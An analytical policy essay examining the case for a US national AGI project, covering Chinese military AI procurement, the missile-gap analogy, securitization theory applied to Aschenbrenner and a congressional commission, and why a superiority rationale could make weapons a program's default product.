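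CNAS wants the government to judge Chinese systems by what they can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American model is better. It argues that constant attention to how Chinese and American models rank makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Its own case doesn't depend on a race to AGI, and its six recommendations, which cover testing, security warnings and sharing information with allies, don't include a national AGI project.

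### What the Chinese military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is adopting AI. The most detailed public evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves, focusing on uses such as command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

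Many of the PLA's requests were for tools to counter American strengths, especially by detecting ships and submarines. One sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to make and detect deepfakes, and for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA hopes will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply and looking for suppliers beyond the usual defense companies. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

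An AGI project would need enormous computing clusters and years of steady funding, while the PLA asked for many small products and sometimes for existing models such as DeepSeek's. The documents can't rule out a secret AGI project, though, because the PLA would be unlikely to advertise one to new suppliers. They also don't show which products worked or reached the troops. The study is strong evidence that the PLA wants AI for war, but only weak evidence that it isn't seeking AGI.

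Probasco and colleagues warn that the PLA could use AI better than the American military does, even if American companies keep building the best models. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races with China, including races to put AI into national security agencies and into the economy. A project meant to compete in the military race would have to supply tools to the armed forces, so the best evidence about China is a stronger argument for building military products than for building AGI.

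### The American intelligence assessment

The March 2026 annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI. According to the assessment, China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030 and is spreading AI at scale at home and abroad. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI is far more prominent in this assessment than in the previous two. The assessment also describes how AI was used to choose targets in recent wars, and presents American leadership in AI as a first-mover advantage.

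Its section on AI doesn't mention AGI. This is modest evidence that the agencies either hadn't found a Chinese AGI program or weren't confident enough to announce one. They might have left out what they knew to protect their sources, but they published a judgment about China's aim for 2030 and could have stated an AGI aim in equally general terms.

The public evidence as of late 2026 suggests that China could start a race to AGI, since it has capable laboratories, a growing chip industry and a government able to command both, but it doesn't support Helberg's claim that China is already racing. It is harder to judge whether an American project would provoke China to start, but China's chip program is a worrying precedent. Chan told Congress that two rounds of American technology controls, under the first Trump administration and then under President Biden in 2022 and 2023, together led Chinese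 policymakers to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. An openly declared American race could likewise lead them to prioritize AGI.

### The missile gap

Lovely compared the claim about China to the missile gap of the late 1950s. In 1957 the U.S. Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and it helped justify a large American buildup. In fact, the Soviet Union had four such missiles when the United States had dozens.

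According to Minval, the Air Force based its forecast on what Soviet factories could produce. It treated a capacity to build missiles as a decision to build them, and anyone who cites China's laboratories and chips as proof of a race to AGI makes the same mistake. The episode also shows that a false estimate can last for years when politicians and the armed forces benefit from it.

American overestimates of the Soviet missile force don't show that the claim about China is false. The Soviet Union did test the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and it built many hundreds in the following decade. American agencies have also underestimated a rival. In September 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Satellites could eventually settle the argument about missiles because missiles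 can be counted from space. Satellite images can also show a large data center, but not whether its computers are training an AGI or running a shopping service.

### Racing as insurance

Someone who accepts that China probably isn't racing can still argue for an American project as insurance. If the first AGI might bring a decisive advantage, even a small chance that China will build it first could justify a large effort to prevent that. The United States might also learn of a Chinese project too late to catch up, because large data centers take years to build. This argument is better than Helberg's because it requires only that a race be possible, which is hard to deny.

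How much a national AGI project is worth as insurance against China building AGI first depends on how much the United States would lose if that happened. The case that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive military advantage is much weaker than the case that it would gain a temporary one. Harris and Harris expected their project to cost well over $300 billion a year. A hurried project would also have less time to make its systems safe, and it would give Chinese spies a new target.

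The comparison with a house fails if China would race in response, since buying fire insurance doesn't normally start a fire. Katzke and Futerman's game can show how much this matters. In the version where mutual restraint is worth 3, a state needs to be at least 50% confident that its rival will hold back before holding back itself. That assumes neither state's choice affects the other's. If racing would certainly make the rival race, racing is worth only 1. Holding back is worth 3p, where p is the chance that the rival also holds back, so the state needs to be only about 33% confident. With the original payoff of 10, the threshold was already low, and it falls only from 11% to 10%.

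Policies cheaper than a national project would address much of the same risk. The government could improve security at American laboratories, collect better intelligence on Chinese ones and plan how it would expand a project in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends similar measures even for a project that already exists. She would have one division track rivals' progress and another develop ways to verify an international agreement, and she wants the leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if they can't run it safely. These measures wouldn't help much if a Chinese project could go from a secret start to AGI in a few months, but they make more sense if it would need years and a lot of visible construction.

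The insurance argument could also justify spending indefinitely, because China will always be able to start racing. A government that relied on it would need to decide in advance what evidence would make it spend more or less. It would have good reason to spend more if China moved to centralize computing power or ordered its leading companies to stop releasing their models. Transformer had found no sign of such centralization by the spring of 2026. That August, according to Minval, Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, and then let anyone download it.

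## Securitization theory applied to national AI programs

A claim about a foreign threat can change policy whether or not it is true, as the missile gap did. Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, tries to explain how such claims win acceptance and what governments can do once the claims are accepted. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone persuades others that survival depends on it.

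In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman, who also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, compares two threats from a neighboring country. If a coal plant just across the border killed ten of a country's citizens a year through air pollution, nobody would expect the country to bomb it. If the neighbor fired a missile that killed five, the country might well bomb the launch site. The comparison is a little unfair, because a missile also suggests that more may follow, but people clearly don't decide what to treat as a security problem by the number of deaths alone.

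### The parts of a securitizing move

A securitizing move is an attempt to turn an issue into a matter of security. A speaker declares an existential threat, meaning a danger to the survival of something valued, and asks for exceptional measures. The valued thing, known in the theory as the referent object, is usually a state, but it can also be a religion, a way of life or the human species. An audience then decides whether to accept the claim. The audience is whoever can give the speaker the necessary permission or support, such as voters, a legislature or a president's advisers.

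In normal politics, people debate an issue in public and weigh it against other goals. Securitization "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", according to a 1998 book quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). The government might then keep its work secret from the legislature, spend without the usual scrutiny or detain people without trial.

If the audience rejects the claim of a threat, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move" and the securitization has failed, according to E-International Relations. A speaker can also succeed with one audience and fail with another. In 2002 the Bush administration persuaded Congress to authorize force against Iraq, but it never persuaded the United Nations Security Council, and it invaded anyway.

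It is less clear how much acceptance counts as success. A strict test would require the audience to support the exceptional measures. Buzan and his co-authors require only that the claim win enough support to justify the measures, even if the government doesn't adopt them.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) thought an attempt to frame an issue as a security threat was more likely to succeed under three conditions. The claim should follow a recognizable form, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should have authority with the audience. The threat should resemble things people already fear, such as tanks at a border. Stritzel (2007) found the theory too vague in places and saw tensions between its parts.

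### In the name of the nation or of humanity

Nathan Sears, a political scientist whose dissertation abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, used the theory to ask why governments so often fail to act against dangers that everyone shares. He contrasted two ways of describing the same danger. In national securitization, the speaker wants to protect the nation, usually from a rival, and typically calls for more military strength. In humanity securitization, the speaker wants to protect the whole species from the danger and asks rivals to restrain themselves together. Sears argued that when the national version wins among the great powers, they fear one another more than they fear the shared danger. He thought the outcome depended on the stability of the balance of power, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

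One of his cases is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to bring atomic energy under international control. Scientists in the Manhattan Project began calling for world control before the first bomb test, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* concludes from the years 1944 to 1951 that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support.

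In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. Shils recounts in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet Union refused to accept the commission majority's reports in December 1946 and September 1947, while the majority rejected the Soviet proposals of June 1947. By then Congress had passed a law that sharply restricted sharing atomic information with other countries, so the United States was following a national approach while proposing an international one.

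The leaders' beliefs fit Sears's account. President Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a 2026 paper building on Sears's work. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the bomb and found it hard to give up.

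It is harder to show that the national framing caused the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build his own bomb in August 1945, and the two governments had many other reasons to distrust each other. Their rivalry may have produced both the national framing and the deadlock, in which case different language wouldn't have changed much. Sears partly allowed for this by including the balance of power among his variables.

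Acting for national reasons can also lead to safer outcomes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states gave up biological weapons programs because they judged that doing so served their own security, before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (though the Soviet Union secretly kept its program). They see similar possibilities in AI. A government that made its companies protect their models from Chinese spies would also be protecting those models from terrorists. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, likewise describes national security and the survival of humanity as often intertwined, since a state can't survive a catastrophe that destroys civilization. The outcome depends on which threat a government has in mind and what it does about it, and a speech about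 the nation may not reveal either.

### Two proposals, part by part

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a race to AGI and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* have different strengths as securitizing moves.

| Part | The commission's recommendation | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | An official body that advises Congress | A former OpenAI employee with no public office |
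| What is under threat | American leadership in AGI | The United States and the "free world" |
| Source of the threat | Unstated, presumably China | China and other authoritarian states, and AI that escapes control |
| Audience | Congress, then the executive branch | AI researchers and national security officials |
| Exceptional measures | A program to race to AGI, with DX priority | A government project, with core researchers at a secure site |
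| Acceptance by late 2026 | Officials and analysts repeat the comparison, but Congress doesn't appear to have funded the program | Wide attention, but no government takeover of frontier research |

The commission had the authority that the theory requires, but its recommendation is an incomplete securitizing move. A country can lose its lead in a technology and survive, so losing "leadership" isn't obviously an existential threat, and the commissioners didn't explain in the recommendation why it would be. Jacob Helberg supplied the missing threat when he told reporters that China was racing. Readers may also have supplied it, because many know the Manhattan Project as a response to the fear of a Nazi bomb.

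The proposed measures were less exceptional than the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests. The commissioners publicly asked Congress for money, long contracts and a priority rating that already exists in law. The government hid the original Manhattan Project from nearly all of Congress, which was a much clearer break with normal politics. A program that began with a public vote could still become secret later, but the commissioners didn't recommend that.

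Whether Congress and the executive branch accepted the move depends on how strict the test is. Gibbons writes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become dominant and is now everywhere in government rhetoric. That might meet the looser test, but it is weak evidence, because an official can use a famous name to make a program sound important without believing that the country's survival is at stake. By the strict test, Congress hasn't accepted the move, since it doesn't appear to have funded the race that the commissioners asked for.

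Aschenbrenner had much less authority but followed the form of a securitizing move far more closely. He described a threat to the survival of free countries, a period after which it would be too late to catch up, and a government project as the way out. He also made clear that he was asking for an exception. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him saying that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry". Dubach calls the proposal the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. This overstates it, because Aschenbrenner allowed for contracts or a joint venture with private companies.

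Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitization, in which the United States represents the free world. Futerman reached the same view, partly by counting words. He found "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and judged that only one of seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger of AGI to humanity. These counts are a crude measure, because Aschenbrenner wrote at length about controlling superintelligence without necessarily using those words. But Aschenbrenner also said the scenario that most kept him awake was China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher, which supports Futerman's reading.

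The lack of a government project doesn't mean that officials have rejected Aschenbrenner's case for one, because the date by which he expected it hasn't passed. His essay's early readers were probably people in AI, whom he invited to imagine themselves working on the project. They can't authorize it, but the officials who can would need their expertise.

### Whether race talk creates the race

Aschenbrenner presented the government project as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that such a forecast helps bring about what it predicts. If American officials believe that survival depends on getting superintelligence first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. China's leaders may then see an American project and start their own. By then, each government would have evidence for its fears, and neither would trust the other enough to negotiate.

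Futerman also argues that AGI might cost so much that only a government would pay for it, and that a government would pay only if it thought the matter urgent enough to override other spending. Persuading officials of the urgency would then bring AGI forward by years. This part of his argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the big cloud companies have since invested heavily on their own. Private money may be enough to keep the technology advancing without a national project, though perhaps not as fast.

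He also doubts that the United States could race now and slow down later for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. By then the government would have spent years telling its staff and the public that the lead was a matter of survival, and it would have to persuade them that giving up part of it was safe. The Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany surrendered, is a reasonable precedent for his concern.

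Several readers replied that describing a danger isn't the same as producing it. Stephen Clare objected that Futerman had treated the choice as one between narratives and had neglected incentives. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Clare argued that critics who thought he was wrong had to show why his model of the world was wrong, not just say that he had picked the wrong narrative. Joseph Miller made a similar point to a reader who suspected Aschenbrenner of trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Miller said the claims were empirical, so anyone who thought they were false should explain why.

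Futerman admitted missing the passage about a treaty but still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed the idea too quickly, and Clare agreed. They continued to disagree about the burden of proof. Clare wanted a comparison with the dangers of cooperation, which might include the spread of dangerous technology and lasting authoritarian rule. Futerman answered that an unstable treaty wouldn't make national securitization the best choice, because governments could also regulate AI through ordinary politics.

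Both sides are partly right because Aschenbrenner made two kinds of claim. Predictions don't affect whether superintelligence is possible or whether people could control it. But they can affect whether governments race, in the same way that a confident forecast of a bank run can cause one by giving depositors a reason to withdraw their money. Some banks really are insolvent, though, and keeping quiet about them doesn't help depositors. The argument that such forecasts are self-fulfilling is thus a good reason to demand strong evidence before announcing a race, but not to suppress that evidence if it exists.

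Nobody has shown that the essay changed what the American or Chinese government did. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes the related argument that grand, unverifiable promises about AGI attract investment that could help to build it. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure this effect either. It also describes a different political result, in which private companies and investors, not the state, become the guardians of the technology.

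### Research on the United States and China

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how far securitization had gone in the United States. They coded 25 texts from government bodies, technical experts and the news media, separating the language of threats from the language of risk. Threat language usually involves an adversary and a demand for urgent, exceptional action. Risk language describes an uncertain harm to be met with precaution, often through ordinary regulation.

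Official bodies differed a great deal. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.32% of the codings concerned regulation and 1.60% militarization. In an NSCAI report that the researchers date to 2019, 3.34% concerned regulation and 10.67% militarization. They also counted 696 references to China in that report. They think an agency's mandate partly explains the difference, since a commission on national security is likely to look for threats. The party in power might also explain some of it, but they had too few documents to tell.

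Their method has trouble distinguishing texts that describe militarization from texts that call for it. The highest share of militarization they report, 43.7%, was in a Congressional Research Service study of AI and national security. The Service informs Congress and doesn't campaign for policies, so the figure probably reflects the subject it was asked to cover. They also thank Futerman for comments on their article, so their agreement with him about *Situational Awareness* is not fully independent support.

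The best-known study of China is Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*. Zeng argued that the central government had used security language to win over local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public. In his account, even an authoritarian government needs to persuade an audience, because it relies on many people to carry out its plans. He also warned that treating AI as a security matter could undermine China's own goals for the technology. The article predates ChatGPT and concerns AI in general, so it isn't evidence that Beijing has securitized AGI.

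### What the theory leaves open

Securitization theory offers no way to tell whether a threat is real. The steps from speech to exceptional measures would look the same whether a government invented the threat, exaggerated it or described it accurately. Calling a proposal a securitizing move is therefore not an argument against it. Anyone who wants to reject the commission's program still has to examine the evidence about China and the likely military value of AGI.

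Acceptance is also hard to observe, because an audience may support a program for jobs, prestige or local contracts while repeating the language of survival. E-International Relations criticizes the classic version of the theory for concentrating on political leaders. Other scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, argue that securitization can happen through routine work, such as surveillance and administration, without any dramatic speech. If they are right, a national AI program could become a security program through budget categories and clearance rules before Congress debates whether AGI threatens survival.

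People who worry about AI safety use the same form of argument. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by many leading researchers, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as securitization in the name of humanity. The statement could be correct and still be used to justify drastic measures. The most extreme example they mention is government surveillance of whole populations to stop anyone from developing destructive technology. They would prefer to handle most AI risks through normal politics, as regulators already do with medicines and aircraft.

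### Who would define a program's products

Securitization theory predicts that fewer people will decide how to respond to a threat once an audience accepts that it endangers national survival. Rataj's thesis, which draws on the 1998 book, describes threats as a chance for powerful actors to avoid democratic control. In a national AGI project, the president's security advisers, the defense secretary and the intelligence chiefs would gain the most influence over requirements. Scientists could help make the case for the project and then lose their say in it, as many scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy did after 1945.

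A different framing would probably let different people set the project's tasks. If Congress funded a project mainly to manage the risks of AI, regulators and safety researchers would have a better claim to do so, and they might ask for tests and methods of control. If governments acted together to protect humanity, they would need ways to verify one another's promises, and international inspectors might be among the main users of what the project built.

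Treating AGI as a security threat doesn't determine what a national program would produce. Apollo and Operation Warp Speed were also responses to threats, and neither was a weapons program, but political leaders chose a specific civilian goal for each at the start. The commission didn't choose one for AGI, and it gave a task only to the secretary of defense. If Congress agreed that there was a threat but didn't set a goal, the secretary would be well placed to set one.

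## Why a superiority rationale might make weapons the default product

If Congress founded an AGI project to gain military superiority over China, building weapons would be what Congress funded the project to do. A program drifts from its mission when it moves away from its stated purpose without anyone formally changing that purpose, so weapons work would count as drift only if the project had started with a civilian or general purpose. Samuel Hammond's proposed AI safety project would be drifting if its staff started writing attack software for the Air Force, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's project wouldn't, because he described it as a defense project from the start.

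The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's program is harder to classify, because it aims at AGI "leadership" without a named product or user. If it ended up making weapons, they would be its default product, meaning what it makes unless someone with authority decides otherwise.

Drift and a military default need different remedies. When a program drifts, an auditor can compare its work with the law that created it and direct it back to its legal purpose. But an auditor would find nothing wrong with weapons made by a program created to achieve military superiority. Anyone who wanted other products would have to persuade Congress to write them into the law, preferably before the program had staff and customers.

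Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, followed several years of calls for proposals from a Defense Department fellowship for university scientists. In 2016 the neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later calls the interfaces were for connecting troops to AI systems. The fellowship was military throughout, but one of its medical aims gave way to a combat aim as officials rewrote the topic.

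### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting weapons by default goes like this:

1. The reason for founding a program sets the measure of its success.
2. Military superiority comes from capabilities that forces have in the field, not from a model alone.
3. The officials who control a program's priority and money ask for their own uses first.
4. No civilian customer has equal standing with those officials.

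So the program will produce weapons and intelligence tools unless someone intervenes.

The claims about success and fielding explain why managers would want to make weapons, and those about money and customers why other people would push them to. Either pair might be enough to make weapons the default product. For example, a project might still make weapons because the Pentagon controlled its budget, even if its founding reason were empty rhetoric.

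The words "unless someone intervenes" make the conclusion too easy to defend. A supporter can dismiss Apollo, an apparent counterexample, by saying that President Kennedy intervened when he chose the Moon. The argument is testable only if intervention is defined narrowly, for example as a decision to require a particular civilian product or to forbid a military one. Then a program founded for superiority, with no named product, would count against the argument if it made mostly civilian goods without such a decision.

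### Founding reasons that bind nobody

Politicians often call a bill a defense measure to help it pass. The 1956 law behind the American highway network named it the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways, though most of its users have been commuters and truckers. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for student loans and language teaching. The National Security Commission on AI also gave a strategic rationale for research money that would have gone mostly to nonmilitary work.

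These cases show that a military reason doesn't always produce military goods. But the highway and education laws both named a civilian product, and civilian agencies ran the programs, so neither officials nor the public had to infer from the word "defense" what to build. The commission's AGI recommendation names no product, so the reason for founding the project would have much more influence on what officials decided to build.

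A superiority rationale might not lead a project's managers to weapons. "Leadership" is hard to measure, and managers who face a budget hearing every year need something they can report. In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar problem, now called goal displacement, in which officials adopt a rule as a means to an end and following the rule gradually becomes the end. The managers of an AGI project could come to treat the number of tools delivered to military commands as their goal, but they could also settle on scores on public tests of AI models, where a lead over China is easy to show. The project would then produce models that are good at tests, and the armed forces might get very little.

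A different founding reason would suggest a different measure of success. Harris and Harris claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project. A project founded only to stop theft would succeed if nobody stole anything, and its products would be guarded buildings, vetted staff and secure computers. Both proposals go beyond security, but the comparison suggests that when nobody has named a product, the founding reason narrows the choice of measures without settling it.

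### Building the model first and choosing its uses later

The claim about fielding is the best supported of the four. A lead in models gives a country little military advantage until its forces can use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists keeping a lead in AI and turning that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American national project. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, so they are not looking for reasons to build weapons.

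The AGI project itself would not necessarily have to field weapons. A bomber is designed as a weapon from the start, but a general model can write a virus or a vaccine study, and its builders could put off choosing between such uses until the model exists. The project might then deliver only the model, and whether it had made weapons would depend partly on labels. Widder and colleagues found a similar problem at Carnegie Mellon University, where a military vehicle called Crusher was counted as "non-weapons" research in a discussion of research ethics because the university hadn't put any weapons on it.

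Putting off the choice is harder for hardware, because drones and interceptors take much longer to field than cyber tools. Managers who took superiority seriously would have a reason to start on them early, even if the model's other uses were still undecided.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a way to make the later choice explicit. In her project, a civilian-led board of technical experts would vote before a model's training began, after the main training, before the project used the model internally, and whenever the model received new permissions. Each step would need a supermajority, and the board could approve some internal uses and refuse others. But she designed these votes to judge whether it is safe to proceed, and a targeting tool that reliably obeyed its operators might pass easily. To change the default, the board would also need the power to refuse a use because it involved weapons.

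She also wants the leaders to plan from the beginning how they would use any decisive advantage without violence and without taking away rivals' sovereignty. She admits this may be impossible. Planning early would at least force officials to discuss uses before the armed forces had products to defend.

A U.S. Air Force grant program offers some evidence on what happens when a military buyer leaves the use open. The program traditionally funded small firms to research narrowly specified products, such as a substitute for silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared applicants who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one, among 2,283 firms that had never won before. An open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract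 outside the program by 11.4 percentage points and its chance of venture capital by 12. A conventional award had neither effect, but made the firm more likely to win another grant from the same program.

This supports the case for choosing uses later, since the Air Force got more when it specified less. But it doesn't suggest that an open request leads away from weapons. Anduril, a start-up that makes military technology, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019, knowing that the buyer was the military. By the end of 2023, it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. However, the firms in the study had all chosen to apply to the Air Force, so they may have been more interested in military work than an AGI laboratory's staff would be.

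### What sponsors ask for

Defense agencies ask for defense uses even when they fund basic research. Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents from the department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. The fellowship with the neuroscience topic is advertised as "blue sky" research, but the work must relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for laser-sensing research at historically Black colleges and universities mentions aiming artillery as a possible use. Scientists who want the money therefore have a reason to mention such uses.

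Academics also influenced the department's calls. Widder and colleagues noticed that new techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became popular among academics. In revisions of one 2013 call for social science, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a then-fashionable algorithm. As late as 2018 the department complained in one call of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and it banned the technique in several, yet within a few years AI appeared throughout them. The department seems to have had much less control over the methods than over the uses it asked for. The argument about defaults depends on roughly this division, in which scientists could decide how to build an AGI while the sponsor decided what to do with it.

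The study is limited as evidence because Widder and colleagues are open critics of military funding, chose documents to illustrate their argument, and looked at what officials requested rather than what scientists then did. Some researchers presumably mentioned battlefield uses in their proposals without changing their research.

The department is more direct when it buys finished AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the department's June announcement that troops would get a range of AI tools to achieve "true decision superiority".

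Military sponsors could still ask for protection before anything else, as Aschenbrenner expects. Some of the tasks he lists would help civilians directly, such as securing power grids against hackers and defending against new diseases. If he is right, the first products might be software patches and vaccines rather than weapons.

Whether a tool is defensive can depend on who receives its output. Suppose the project's model finds a flaw in widely used software. Telling the manufacturer makes everyone safer, while telling only a military command supplies part of a weapon. The National Security Agency has long faced this choice, and its record shows that an agency can choose protection most of the time and still produce a dangerous weapon. In 2015 it said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. But it also kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret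 for years and built a spying tool that exploited it. Hackers published the tool in 2017, and the WannaCry attackers then used it to disrupt British hospitals.

This objection changes the conclusion. The default product would be whatever national security officials want, and in the early years much of that could be protective. Intelligence and cyber tools would probably come next, because they are quick to build from a general model.

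### Customers with more money than the Pentagon

The claim that no civilian customer has equal standing with the military looks wrong for today's laboratories. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives third-quarter figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

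| Revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 17% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 1.2% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | 1.2% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | 2% |

The two companies have counted revenue differently, and the real shares are smaller because $200 million is the most the Pentagon could pay over the whole contract. When Anthropic signed, the contract could have been a serious part of its income. By the autumn of 2026, about a year later, the company was earning $200 million in a little over a day. It also had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and presumably few of them wanted weapons.

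Anthropic's experience suggests that this kind of income lets a company refuse some military uses of its models. After Anthropic did so, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Its revenue still grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters. But the government's influence extends beyond what it pays. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

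Commercial revenue protected Anthropic's freedom to refuse, but the Pentagon could still get AI from other suppliers. By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work from Anthropic's models to theirs, according to Fortune.

A laboratory that loses money is in a weaker position, because whoever covers its losses can set conditions. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Investors cover those losses for now, and the Pentagon couldn't easily replace them with its existing AI money. The $1.8 billion it requested for AI in 2024 would cover about two weeks of OpenAI's losses at that rate. Anthropic lost only $567 million in the same quarter and had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s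 IPO prospectus*, so it has little need of a government rescue.

None of this would hold for a state-funded project. Harris and Harris expect theirs to cost well over $300 billion a year, and Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's sales at about $50 billion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter sales imply about $68 billion a year. If the government paid $300 billion a year, it would go from a minor customer to the main one, spending roughly two and a half times what both companies' customers spend together.

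The government could also keep the project's best models off the market. Civilian customers would then have no influence over the project, because it couldn't sell to them at any price. In a looser arrangement, the companies would keep selling while they worked for the government. Revenue would still give civilian customers some influence, but a DX rating could put the government's equipment orders ahead of civilian orders regardless of price. The main exception is Harris and Harris's plan, in which private investors would profit from models that are safe to sell.

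The revenue comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that a light program of contracts would turn the laboratories into weapons makers. However, it is a poor guide to a centralized, government-funded project, because creating one would change the revenues being compared.

### The same project in two departments

Two hypothetical AGI projects, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Department of Defense, have the same fixed budget and the same scientists. The only reason stated in law for either project is staying ahead of China.

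Both copies would probably train much the same general model first. The Energy copy could then choose among several kinds of user, because it would work among the national laboratories, which would want models for fusion, new materials and the power grid, as well as for nuclear weapons, which take up roughly half of the department's budget. The Defense copy would have one kind of user, military commands, and would have to meet their written requirements to get most of the research money.

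If the products differed a lot, the department would matter more than the founding reason. They probably would differ for the first few years. But each year Congress would ask the Energy copy how it had kept the country ahead of China, and a better battery simulation would sound weaker than a tool that Cyber Command had used. The Defense Department could also build weapons from the Energy copy's model, much as the armed forces provided the bombers and missiles for the Atomic Energy Commission's bombs.

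Putting the project in the Energy Department would probably delay weapons becoming the default product and add civilian products alongside them, but wouldn't prevent it. Even Harris and Harris's project, which the Energy Department would probably oversee, would have military users from the start. A law that named civilian users and reserved computing time for them would do more to keep weapons from becoming the default.

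### A rival that drops out

Suppose that three years into an American project, China stops training frontier models, inspectors can confirm it, and the United States will keep its lead. If a program's rationale determines what it makes, demand for new weapons should fall, and the staff should either leave or turn to medicine and energy.

History gives mixed evidence on whether programs outlive their reasons. The Kennedy administration knew by the end of 1961 that the missile gap was false, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was still a dangerous rival, so that decision wasn't simply habit. Civilian organizations also outlive their original purposes. In a 1957 book, published shortly after the polio vaccine arrived, the sociologist David Sills studied the American charity that had raised money to fight the disease. The charity had offices and thousands of volunteers,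 and in 1958 it turned to birth defects.

In 1970, a year after the first Apollo landing, the government canceled the last three planned landings. Apollo had clearly achieved its goal, which made it easier to cut. A project dedicated to AGI "leadership" would have no clear point at which it had achieved its goal. Its managers could say that China might start again, or that some other country might, and its military users would want upgrades to the tools they already had.

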